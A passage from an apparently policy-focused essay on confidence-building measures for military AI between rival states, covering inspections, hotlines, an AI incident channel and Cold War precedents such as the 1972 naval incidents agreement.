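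The penalty also has to come in time to matter, so this kind of verification would be most useful in a long peacetime rivalry, where both governments expect to deal with each other for decades.

Governments may also hesitate to use the inspection rights they negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows any member to demand a sudden inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, and the accused state is likely to demand one in return. Routine inspections under a fixed annual quota avoid some of these problems because no state has to make an accusation to start one.

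### Smaller steps that could come sooner

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notice of exercises and exchanges of information, lower suspicion without limiting anyone's forces. They are much less demanding for governments than inspections, and they came earlier in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972 and began inspecting each other's missile bases in 1988.

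The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is one such measure. Some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline. It isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If the channel covers only faults in commercial models, it will not help two navies whose AI planners have misread each other.

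A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Messages can fail to arrive even when both sides want them to. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the warning never reached the radar crew. If a military used AI planners, notice of a rival's exercise would have to reach the software as well as the foreign ministry, or the software might treat the exercise as the start of an invasion.

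In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested, among other measures for military AI, an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modelled it on a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to signal their intentions at sea. The two navies met every year to review incidents, without waiting for their governments to settle larger disputes. American and Chinese officers could hold similar meetings on AI planning. They might notify each other of exercises in which software directs large forces, describe how they test their staffs, and name the officials who must approve an attack on the other's territory.

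States can also evade such measures. European rules entitle other states to send observers to an exercise of 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops for a large exercise in 2017, but Western governments suspected that many more were taking part. States could also understate their numbers under a rule requiring notice when AI directs more than 10,000 troops. That rule would be harder to verify, because outsiders could count the troops but not tell whether a human or an AI was directing them.

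Confidence-building measures can't help if each government is better off deferring to AI whatever its rival does. But in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, a few years of reliable notices and frank meetings might reassure both enough to do so.

An incident channel could also provide some evidence of who is deciding. Suppose the republic's ships turn towards the neighbour's coast, and the neighbour calls to ask why. An officer who has judged the plan can explain that the ships are avoiding a minefield. If an AI wrote the plan and nobody studied it, the officer can only read out what the system displays or ask for more time. The two sides could practise this several times a year, with one picking a recent movement at random and the other explaining it within an hour. A good liar could pass, and so could an officer reading a clear explanation written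 by the AI. But follow-up questions about what would make the ships turn back would be harder to answer by reading from a screen, and preparing for them would give both staffs a reason to understand their own orders.
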